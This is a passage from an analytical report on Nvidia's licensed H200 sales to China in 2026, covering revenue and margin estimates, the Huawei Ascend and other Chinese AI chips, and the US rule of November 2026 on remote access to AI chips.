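*Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) gives the company's forecast for the January quarter as $130.0 billion, which also excludes China. This time sales there may actually be zero, because Kress said on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips.

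### Why a company leaves out sales it may well make

Investors judge a company against its outlook, and a shortfall usually hurts the share price more than an equally large beat helps it. The range in Nvidia's outlook was also narrow compared with the Chinese sales. Suppose Nvidia had correctly guessed in August that it could sell China $2.4 billion of chips, and had added that to its forecast. The midpoint would have risen to $110.4 billion and the bottom of the range to about $108.2 billion. If the NDRC had then refused every chip and everything else had gone as forecast, Nvidia would have taken in $108.0 billion, which is below that range.

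Export licences had not guaranteed Nvidia sales in China before. In August 2025, some Chinese customers had US licences for the weaker H20, but Nvidia had not shipped any chips under them, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). H20 sales were only about $50 million in the following quarter, and VectorShift's summary of that quarter's results notes that the large orders never came. Nvidia blamed geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China.

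Nvidia was also under little pressure to include doubtful Chinese orders in its forecast, because it couldn't make enough chips for its other customers. Kress said in August 2026 that customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100% in the next financial year, but that supply would limit Nvidia to about 70%.

### Less than 1% in the July quarter

Data-centre revenue in the July quarter was $89.0 billion, so "less than 1%" means less than $890 million. Nvidia has not published the price of the chips, but $890 million would cover about 29,700 chips at $30,000 each, or 35,600 at $25,000, so the actual number would be lower than that at either price.

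The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received would have brought in $500 million to $600 million at those prices, or 0.6% to 0.7% of data-centre revenue. Nvidia gave only an upper limit, and all of these sales could fall in the July quarter without exceeding it. But Kessler still described exports as "very few" on 14 July, twelve days before the quarter closed, so Nvidia would have had to ship most of the chips in under two weeks. It may instead have sold only a few thousand by 26 July and recorded the rest in the October quarter, which would also be consistent with the limit.

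### How many chips make $2.4 billion?

The October figure is more precise. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on the November call, gives it as $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, of which data centres supplied $107.6 billion, or 93%, according to Nvidia. China's share was therefore

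2.4 ÷ 107.6 ≈ 2.2% of data-centre revenue.

The $2.4 billion was roughly two days' revenue for Nvidia, but it was a large amount for the H200 trade. The table shows how many H200s it represents at several assumed prices, compared with the 579,868 that BIS had licensed by 11 May.

| Assumed revenue per chip | Chips sold | Share of H200s licensed by May |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 96,000 | 17% |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | 14% |
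| $40,000 | 60,000 | 10% |
| $50,000 | 48,000 | 8% |

The first two rows are most plausible if Nvidia was selling bare chips, or chips on the boards that server makers build around. The lower rows allow for complete servers, which cost more per chip. Nvidia probably had not raised its prices to cover the tariff, since it said in its July filing that it could not pass the charge on.

"Hopper" could also cover more than the H200, because the H20 belongs to the same generation. In August Kress named "Hopper 200 products", but in November she said only "Hopper". The total probably included few H20s, if any. Nvidia wrote off its unsold H20s in 2025, so selling them would produce an accounting gain, and the company described such gains as insignificant in the July quarter. It may have sold more H20s after that, but nothing in the reporting suggests it did.

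### More chips than the reported deliveries

A sale of 80,000 to 96,000 chips equals eight to ten batches of the size that ByteDance and Tencent received. Reuters' sources said "several" large internet companies had about 10,000 chips each. If "several" meant four or five, the reported deliveries would account for about half of the sales, or less if Nvidia had recorded some of those deliveries in July.

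Beijing may have let in more batches than reporters learned about. Washington had licensed about 10 Chinese companies by May and three more in July, so there were enough eligible buyers. A total of 96,000 chips would also have been well under the 200,000 limit that The Information's sources mentioned in July.

The buyers may also have taken delivery of some of the chips in Hong Kong. Under American accounting rules, a company normally records a sale when the customer gains control of the goods, whether or not Beijing has allowed them into the mainland. If Tencent bought 20,000 chips and stored them in a Hong Kong warehouse, Nvidia could count the revenue at once. Kress spoke of sales "to China", and Nvidia's US export licences treat Hong Kong as part of China, so her figure may well include such sales.

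Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, which it calls direct customers, and records revenue when they buy. The $2.4 billion could therefore also include revenue from chips that were still in a Lenovo or Foxconn warehouse and had not yet reached ByteDance or any other end customer.

Nvidia's breakdown of revenue by region can't show what the shipments earned. According to its July filing, Nvidia assigns each sale to the place where the direct customer has its headquarters, even if the chips go somewhere else. If Foxconn, which is based in Taiwan, bought H200s and built them into servers for Tencent, the sale would be counted as revenue from Taiwan.

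These explanations can all be partly true, and the published figures don't show how much each one contributed.

### Who owned the chips in Hong Kong?

Nvidia's licensed sales to China totaled less than $3.3 billion over the two quarters. Even at $25,000 each, that is fewer than 132,000 chips, including those that reached the mainland. If the stockpile in Hong Kong held about 600,000 H200s in early November, Nvidia had not recorded a sale for at least 468,000 of them by 25 October.

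Sales to distributors would also have counted as revenue, so Nvidia probably still owned most of the stockpile. It may have delivered some of the chips on terms that postponed the revenue, such as giving a distributor the right to return them. Or Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

### What the tariff took

Nvidia includes tariffs in its cost of revenue, the direct cost of what it sells. The 25% charge on H200s therefore reduces the profit on the $2.4 billion in revenue, but not the revenue itself. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 75% for the whole company in the July quarter.

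In August Kress called the Hopper shipments "dilutive to corporate gross margins", meaning that Nvidia earned less on each dollar of these sales than on its average product. On average, Nvidia spends 25% of a product's price on making and delivering it. If the company declares an H200 at its full sale price and pays the tariff itself, the tariff alone takes 25%, so any manufacturing cost pushes the chip's margin below the 75% average.

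For a chip sold at $30,000, with an assumed production cost of $7,500, the sum is:

$30,000 − $7,500 − $7,500 = $15,000

That is a gross margin of 50%. On the same assumptions, Nvidia would have made $1.2 billion of gross profit on the $2.4 billion of sales in the October quarter, and the US Treasury would have received $600 million.

The Chinese sales lowered Nvidia's overall gross margin only slightly. The company reported 74.8% for the October quarter, and excluding those sales, at their assumed 50% margin, would raise the figure to about 75.3%. Nvidia already had the chips, so the sales were still worth making for a profit of $15,000 per chip, but they were less attractive than selling Blackwell chips to an American cloud company.

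### Unsold chips and the risk of a write-down

Nvidia records an unsold chip as an asset, valued at what it cost the company, which normally includes import duty. At the production cost assumed above, the 500,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in August would have been valued at $3.75 billion. If all of them had passed through the United States, the tariff would have doubled that to $7.5 billion, almost a quarter of the $31.6 billion of inventory that Nvidia reported for 26 July. Kress attributed the recent growth in inventory to preparations for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, and did not mention the H200.

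A company that expects to sell inventory for less than it cost must write it down and record the difference as an expense immediately. It may also have to record a loss on purchase commitments. Nvidia orders chips, memory and factory capacity months before its customers pay, so it may owe suppliers for parts it no longer needs. Nvidia took on this second risk again in March, when it restarted H200 production for Chinese buyers.

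When Washington began to require a licence for the H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. The charge was about 10% of that quarter's revenue, and Nvidia's adjusted gross margin for the quarter was 60.8%.

Nvidia had not reported a comparable charge for the H200 by November 2026. It set aside $985 million for excess inventory and purchase commitments in the July quarter, and $2.1 billion over the half-year, across all its products, but gave no separate figure for the H200. Even if the whole $2.1 billion had been for H200s, it would have covered only 280,000 at $7,500 each, so Nvidia had probably not written off the entire stock. A charge as large as the H20 charge would have cut gross margin in the October quarter by almost four percentage points, but the margin fell by only 0.2 points from the previous quarter. The figures could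 still include a smaller write-down, and a larger one could follow in the January quarter now that the shipments have stopped.

Nvidia is less exposed to a write-down on the H200 than it was on the H20, because American companies had bought the H200 in large numbers, while buyers outside China had better choices than the H20. Under the assumptions above, an H200 on which Nvidia had paid the tariff would have cost the company $15,000. Nvidia would need to write the chip down only if it expected to sell it elsewhere for less than that, which depends on how fast the price of a chip two generations old falls while it remains unsold.

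## Chinese-made AI chips by the time the H200 arrived

Chinese companies still had a use for the H200 in August 2026, because no Chinese chip on sale matched it for training and Chinese factories couldn't make enough of the weaker chips. Three days after the *Financial Times* reported the first deliveries, James called them "already too late for Nvidia" because Chinese chips had cornered the market. That is probably right about Nvidia's market share, most of which Chinese chipmakers had taken over, but wrong if it means that the H200 was no longer useful in China.

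### The main suppliers

Huawei, the telecoms-equipment and phone maker, is the largest Chinese supplier of AI accelerators, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and would make about 1.5 million in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number that year. Epoch AI put Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, most of them several times faster than Huawei's.

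When the H200s arrived, Huawei's two main chips in production were the Ascend 910C, from 2025, and the 950PR, from early 2026. It planned to start selling a third, the 950DT, in the fourth quarter. Eric Xu (2025), a senior Huawei executive, gave the schedule in a speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*.

The two 950 chips suit different stages of a chatbot's work. The model first reads the whole prompt, which is called prefill. This stage depends mainly on arithmetic speed, because the chip uses each weight on many fragments of text at once. The model then writes its answer, which is called decoding and depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decoding and training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, both use the same processor and differ only in their memory and launch date.

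By September 2025 Huawei had installed more than 300 systems, each with up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, for over 20 customers in industries such as internet services, telecoms and manufacturing. If all the systems were full, they held about 115,000 chips.

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is the other leading independent supplier. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times as many as in 2025, and that ByteDance was its largest customer. Hygon, which based its first server processors on designs licensed from AMD, also sells accelerators.

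Alibaba and Baidu design chips mainly for their own cloud services, but state telecoms companies also buy them. China Unicom has used chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, and China Mobile has ordered servers with Baidu's Kunlun chips. T-Head's Zhenwu 810E has 96 gigabytes of memory, about two thirds as much as the H200. Baidu switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips in 2025 and announced a newer inference chip, the M100, for early 2026.

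### The Ascend chips beside the H200

Huawei makes more AI chips than its Chinese rivals and publishes more about them, so the table compares its three models with the H200. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second. The 910C's speed comes from Huawei's rating of 300,000 trillion operations per second for a 384-chip system. Its power figure comes from an April 2025 estimate by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that the same system draws about 559 kilowatts. Dashes mark figures missing from Huawei's 2025 roadmap.

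| | H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | about 990 | about 780 | – | – |
| Speed at 8 bits (floating point) | about 1,979 | no native support | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| TPP | about 15,840 | about 12,500 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Memory | 141 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Power per chip, with its share of the system | 1,275 W | about 1,460 W | – | – |
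| Software | CUDA | CANN | CANN | CANN |

The 950 chips have less computing power than the older 910C. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC in Taiwan made many of these pieces. Huawei had to rely much more on Chinese factories for the 950 and reduced the size of each piece to about 400 square millimetres, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect.

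The 950DT comes close to the H200 at writing text. The 70-gigabyte model from the first section could produce at most about 68 fragments a second for one user on an H200, compared with 57 on a 950DT, 46 on a 910C and 23 on a 950PR. But Epoch AI assumes that Huawei would fit the first 950DTs with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144, which would leave much less room for users' conversations.

The best Ascend chip a company could buy for training in August 2026 was the 910C, as the 950DT was not yet available. The 910C had about four fifths of the H200's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and two thirds of its memory bandwidth. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model largely at 8 bits, which doubles the H200's speed compared with 16 bits but does not speed up the 910C.

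### Software and the models trained on Chinese chips

Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools that developers have tested and improved for almost two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. It divides a model among the chips, schedules when each chip sends its results and gives the arithmetic units work in the meantime. Poor software can therefore waste much of a chip's advertised speed.

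According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This was one company's experience with an older generation of chips, but DeepSeek was among the best in China at getting performance out of unusual hardware.

Huawei has tried to make its software easier to adopt. Huawei (2026) announced that it had opened all of CANN's code to outside developers, and that CANN worked with widely used tools such as PyTorch and vLLM. The 950's processor also supports the style of programming CUDA is based on. Epoch AI thinks more use by Chinese developers could improve CANN considerably, because they would find faults that Huawei could then fix.

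Several Chinese developers have said they trained models on domestic chips. Huawei gave the most detailed account. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights, on 13.2 trillion fragments of text with 8,192 Ascend processors. The formula used earlier for DeepSeek-V3 gives its training compute:

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

That is about three times the figure for DeepSeek-V3 and half the estimate for GPT-4. Huawei also described training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion weights but uses only some of them for each fragment of text, on about 6,000 Ascend chips.

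The speech-technology company iFlytek has said that it trains its Spark models on Huawei hardware. Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips.

These accounts show that large training runs on Chinese chips are possible, but they are weaker evidence that the chips were a good substitute for Nvidia's. Huawei was advertising its own product and could assign the chips' designers to any problem. Training an image generator is also a much smaller job than training a leading chatbot. In July 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) still put Nvidia ahead for training the most advanced models.

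### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 cabinets, and each chip can send data to any other at about 400 gigabytes per second.

Huawei's system looks better against the H200 than against Nvidia's newest racks, which hold 72 chips with faster links. Commentators usually compare it with those racks, but Chinese companies couldn't buy them. An H200 can send about 450 gigabytes per second to the seven other chips in its server, but typically only about 50 to a chip in another server. A model too large for eight chips may therefore run more smoothly on Huawei's system, even though each Huawei chip is slower.

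The price is electricity. Matching the system's 300,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits would take 303 H200s, or 38 servers:

38 × 10.2 kW ≈ 388 kW

Huawei's figure of 559 kilowatts is 44% higher than the figure for the H200 servers, although only Huawei's figure includes the network between cabinets. For training at 8 bits, 19 H200 servers would be enough to match Huawei's system, which would use almost three times as much power.

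The extra electricity the Ascends need costs little compared with the chips. In the 16-bit comparison, they would use about 1.5 million more kilowatt-hours than the H200s over a year at full power, which would cost $120,000 at an assumed 8 cents each. The 303 H200s would cost about $9 million at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier. A Chinese company that can get Ascends but not H200s would hardly be deterred by the added electricity cost.

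Reliability is a harder problem, because one failed part can stop a training run on thousands of chips and force a restart from the last saved copy of the model. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 H200s would stop about every five hours, and the almost 20,000 Ascend 950DTs needed to match its 8-bit speed would stop about every two and a half hours.

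Huawei's systems also need many optical links, which send data as light, because copper cables can't carry it this fast between distant cabinets. Epoch AI notes that the extra switches and optical parts use more power and fail more often than a single rack's equipment. Xu told customers that Huawei had made its optical connections 100 times more reliable and could detect a fault within 100 nanoseconds, though neither improvement would prevent the chips themselves from failing.

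Huawei planned to release its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in the fourth quarter of 2026. It has up to 8,192 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, and its peak speed at 8 bits equals that of about 4,000 H200s. Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at this size, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a cabinet, 16 cabinets to a group and eight groups in all. Data going to a distant group shares its route with other traffic, so engineers have to place each part of a model near the parts it exchanges the most data with, which again depends on the software. Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

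### Why Huawei can't simply make more

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of the 950's processors. Export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it has to build up fine patterns in several passes with older machines. This is slower and raises the risk of defects.

Yield, the share of chips that work, falls quickly as chips get larger. If defects are spread evenly, a common estimate is

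yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²).

Epoch AI assumes, as an example, that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. A piece of silicon the size of the 910C's would then have a yield of about 18%, and one the size of the 950's about 35%. Since smaller pieces also take up less of each wafer, SMIC would get roughly 3.3 times as many working pieces per wafer at the 950's size as at the 910C's. Huawei might therefore accept a slower chip in return for a larger supply.

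High-bandwidth memory limited Chinese AI chip production even more tightly in 2026. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign-made stacks by December 2024, when the United States restricted sales to China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, was only beginning to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory.

The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output by memory type. The last column gives the number of H200s with the same total arithmetic speed, measured at 16-bit precision for the 910C and 8-bit precision for the others.

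| Chip | Memory | Units | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | foreign, smuggled | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a low-cost kind of high-bandwidth memory that it designed itself. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory in phones and laptops, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor to be high-bandwidth memory.

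Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The 910Cs, which account for almost two fifths of the computing power, depend on foreign memory that Huawei can't easily replace. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its monthly production of high-bandwidth memory wafers sixfold during 2026, but new capacity takes months to produce finished chips. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, so the mix is less certain than the total.

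By this estimate, the roughly 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong in November had about 68% of the total arithmetic speed and 75% of the total memory bandwidth of all the Ascends that Huawei was expected to make in 2026. The 20,000 that reached ByteDance and Tencent by August had about 2% of the Ascends' total arithmetic speed. Beijing was holding back enough computing power to ease the shortage considerably and to take many orders away from Huawei.

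### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, shows he meant chips for AI data centres. He was describing current sales, at a time when Nvidia could not sell the H200 in China and had almost stopped selling the H20. The figure did not count Nvidia chips already running there or smuggled chips. It was no longer literally true a year later, when Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in one quarter.

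TrendForce forecast that foreign suppliers would have 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025. Independent Chinese suppliers would have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies designed themselves would have 23%, according to Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. The 34% for 2025 is consistent with Huang's figure of zero because it includes AMD and covers the whole year, including months when Nvidia was still selling the H20.

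Li puts the Chinese share at just over 50%, well below TrendForce's combined 79% for its two domestic groups. Li and TrendForce may define the market differently. Some analysts expected Chinese chips to reach 90% of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei based this on its own data and admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. The claim is still easy to believe, because half a year's production of Ascends would bring in $7.5 billion even at $10,000 each, while Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to less than $3.3 billion over two quarters.

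These figures all support the claim that Nvidia had lost its old position. But Washington banned Nvidia's best products and Beijing restricted the next best, so market share mostly reflects what companies could get and doesn't show that they preferred Chinese chips. It can also overstate how much computing Chinese chips provide, since a server full of 950PRs may count the same as one full of H200s.

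### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese

Beijing had been discouraging purchases since the summer of 2025. Liu's *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* reported that China's internet regulator had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips over data security. But The Standard's *Chinese firms still want Nvidia chips despite government pressure not to buy* cited Reuters' sources, who said officials had called in companies to explain their H20 purchases but had not ordered them to stop. It also reported that demand for Nvidia's chips remained strong because Huawei and Cambricon could not supply enough. Three people in engineering roles at Chinese technology companies also said Nvidia's chips performed better.

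In September 2025 the regulator went further and told companies to stop testing and cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a card Nvidia had designed for China, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards.

The data-centre plan that Beijing drafted in June 2026 was much larger. It called for spending about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network, and at least 80% of the technology would be Chinese, according to Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*. PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the 80% includes the AI chips. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom might run most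 of the sites, which the planners wanted to link into one network by 2028.

The NDRC was drafting the plan and also decided which companies could import H200s. It had a direct reason to limit imports, because every large H200 purchase would weaken demand for the chips its plan depended on.

James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warned that the plan could run into the limits of Chinese chip production. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose half the money goes on AI chips, and 80% of that on Chinese ones at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT:

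$295 billion × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ $20,000 = 5.9 million chips

That is nearly 1.2 million a year, while Huawei was expected to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026. Cheaper chips and other suppliers would make up some of the difference, but the private technology companies wanted those chips too.

### Three million weaker cards

The strongest sign of unmet demand was that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's export-compliant RTX Pro 5500 cards, which Nvidia designed for powerful desktop computers, not for large data centres. The order was worth over $35 billion, at about $11,400 per card. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese customers had ordered more than six million of the cards in total.

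Nvidia could not fill most of the orders. One source said it planned to make at most three million cards for the whole world in 2027, and another said some partners might receive only 5% to 10% of their orders. At those rates, the three companies would get 150,000 to 300,000 cards, worth up to $3.4 billion. Tom's Hardware later put the share at 1% in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. TSMC was expected to use much of its capacity for Nvidia's more profitable Rubin chips, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026).

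As with the H200 orders of December 2025, the total is probably higher than what the companies would have bought, because they expected rationing. But some demand was firm. Tansun Technology, a Shenzhen-listed company, told investors on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, which would cost about $228 million at the reported price.

Kwon describes the RTX Pro 5500 as similar in performance to the 6000D. According to CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), big Chinese companies had shown little interest in the 6000D in September 2025 because they thought it too expensive for what it could do. JPMorgan had expected Nvidia to make about 1.5 million of them in half a year. Nvidia later stopped making the card, and its price in China doubled.

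Nvidia had not improved the product much, so the change must have come from the buyers. They needed far more computing power than a year earlier, and Chinese chipmakers had not supplied it. The cards were also mainly for inference, for which Chinese chips were supposed to be good enough. If even inference chips were in short supply, companies were unlikely to have all the training chips they wanted.

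Despite the orders, Chinese regulators could still stop the RTX Pro 5500, as they had stopped the 6000D. Nvidia planned to deliver samples in December and begin commercial shipments in early 2027. It blamed "outdated" American controls for its position in China, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026).

### How long the H200 would stay useful

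Asking prices for H200 servers on the mainland had roughly tripled in a year, which supports the same conclusion as the card orders. At the exchange rate in the data-centre plan, 6 million yuan for an eight-chip server is about $111,000 per chip, including its share of the server. That is more than five times Epoch AI's assumed price for a 950DT, for about twice the arithmetic speed and 1.2 times the bandwidth. Few buyers would consider such a price if they could get enough Ascends and run their programs on them without trouble. AsiaOne reports that the H200 was especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software.

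However, the H200's advantage over Chinese chips was likely to end with Huawei's Ascend 960, which should have twice the 950DT's speed, memory and bandwidth. On paper, it would match the H200's 8-bit arithmetic speed and have twice the memory and about 1.7 times the bandwidth. Eric Xu's roadmap put its release in the fourth quarter of 2027, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) still gave 2027 as the expected release year.

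A Chinese rival was therefore due to match the H200 a little over a year after the August 2026 arrivals, and the chips in Hong Kong were spending part of that time in storage. Even then, many companies might still want an H200, because Epoch AI expects the shortage of Chinese high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei's output through 2028.

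## November 2026: new American rules and Nvidia's halt

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" its licensed Hopper products, including the H200, to China. Nvidia had just lost its chief executive, and Washington was restricting the rental of chips to Chinese companies that week. Huawei's closest rival to the H200 was still about a year away.

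Jensen Huang had resigned early on Thursday 12 November, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). He resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS announced its new rule in a press release dated Sunday 15 November and made the text public the next day. Kress spoke on Tuesday 17 November, and the rule took effect on Thursday 19 November. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and NPR reported that President Trump claimed credit.

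### The gap the rule was meant to close

Until November, American export controls depended on where a chip went and who received it, and did not cover a company that only used the chip over a network. BIS took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy Nvidia's newest chips and rent them to ByteDance, although Nvidia could not sell ByteDance the same chips.

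BIS's May 2026 guidance did not cover this business, because a Malaysian data-centre operator with Chinese customers was not itself a Chinese company. Megaspeed ran a similar business, and ABC News reports that it supplied Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

For at least a year, some members of Congress had wanted to end the practice. Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing its own rule, which might help it answer its critics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the resulting rule the first policy response to the Huang affair. The affair may explain the rule's timing, but BIS had been reviewing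 remote access since at least August.

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the press release from BIS (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. A few days earlier the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

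### What counts as significant computing

The rule controls the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out, but doesn't treat the rental itself as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. The companies covered have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). "Knowledge" in American export law includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't escape the rule by not asking.

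Computing becomes significant above a total TPP of 12 million. Dividing by the H200's score gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H200s without crossing the threshold. That is about 95 eight-chip servers, which draw just under one megawatt. For Blackwell chips, which have a little over twice the TPP, the limit is around 330. One of the batches of 10,000 H200s that Beijing let in during the summer would be about 13 times the threshold.

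The threshold is still high enough for small companies and for experiments. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 757 H200s would need about four months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, and more than 50 years to match that used for Grok 4. A Chinese developer that wants to train a leading model would have to rent from many separate places at once.

BIS anticipated that too. According to Morrison Foerster, the total covers all "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and copy data as one system. Two halls of 500 H200s each would count as 1,000 if the operator ran them together. How to count several customers is less clear. Morrison Foerster refer to computing provided to "companies", while Wiley Rein refer to "an entity". If each customer had a separate limit, an operator could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H200s each. Morrison Foerster advise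 the industry to address both the threshold and the counting method in its comments to BIS.

The licence requirement also applies after a chip's first sale. An operator that bought chips for local customers and later reassigned them to Chinese customers would need a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content does not apply.

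Stan reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This would help ByteDance, whose video apps depend on such systems. Beijing reportedly limits imported H200s to processing public data, which would rule out much of that work, so ByteDance may still find it easier to rent American chips abroad.

### Five more countries

Under a second part of the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rented 1,000 H200s to ByteDance would presumably still need a licence.

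The table applies both parts to some invented cases.

| Chips supplied | Before 19 November | From 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| H200s for Tencent's own data centre in Hong Kong | licence, case-by-case review | the same |
| H200s for a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore | licence, probably refused | the same |
| H200s for a Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | no licence enforced | licence, because of the country |
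| 1,000 H200s for a Japanese company to rent to ByteDance | no licence enforced | licence, because of the use |
| 500 H200s for a Japanese company to rent to ByteDance, its only Chinese customer | no licence enforced | no licence |
| H200s for an American company in Malaysia with only American customers | no licence enforced | no licence, but reports |

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the first part as a restriction on data centres in arms-embargoed nations. That description is too narrow because, as the Japanese cases show, the restriction depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters.

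The rule also formally removes most of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. Factories that make and package chips must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer is in an affected country. This could make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, as Huawei did when TSMC made silicon for the Ascend 910C.

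### What starts later

BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, so it binds exporters before the public has commented. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) notes that agencies usually issue such rules only when they think waiting would do harm. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

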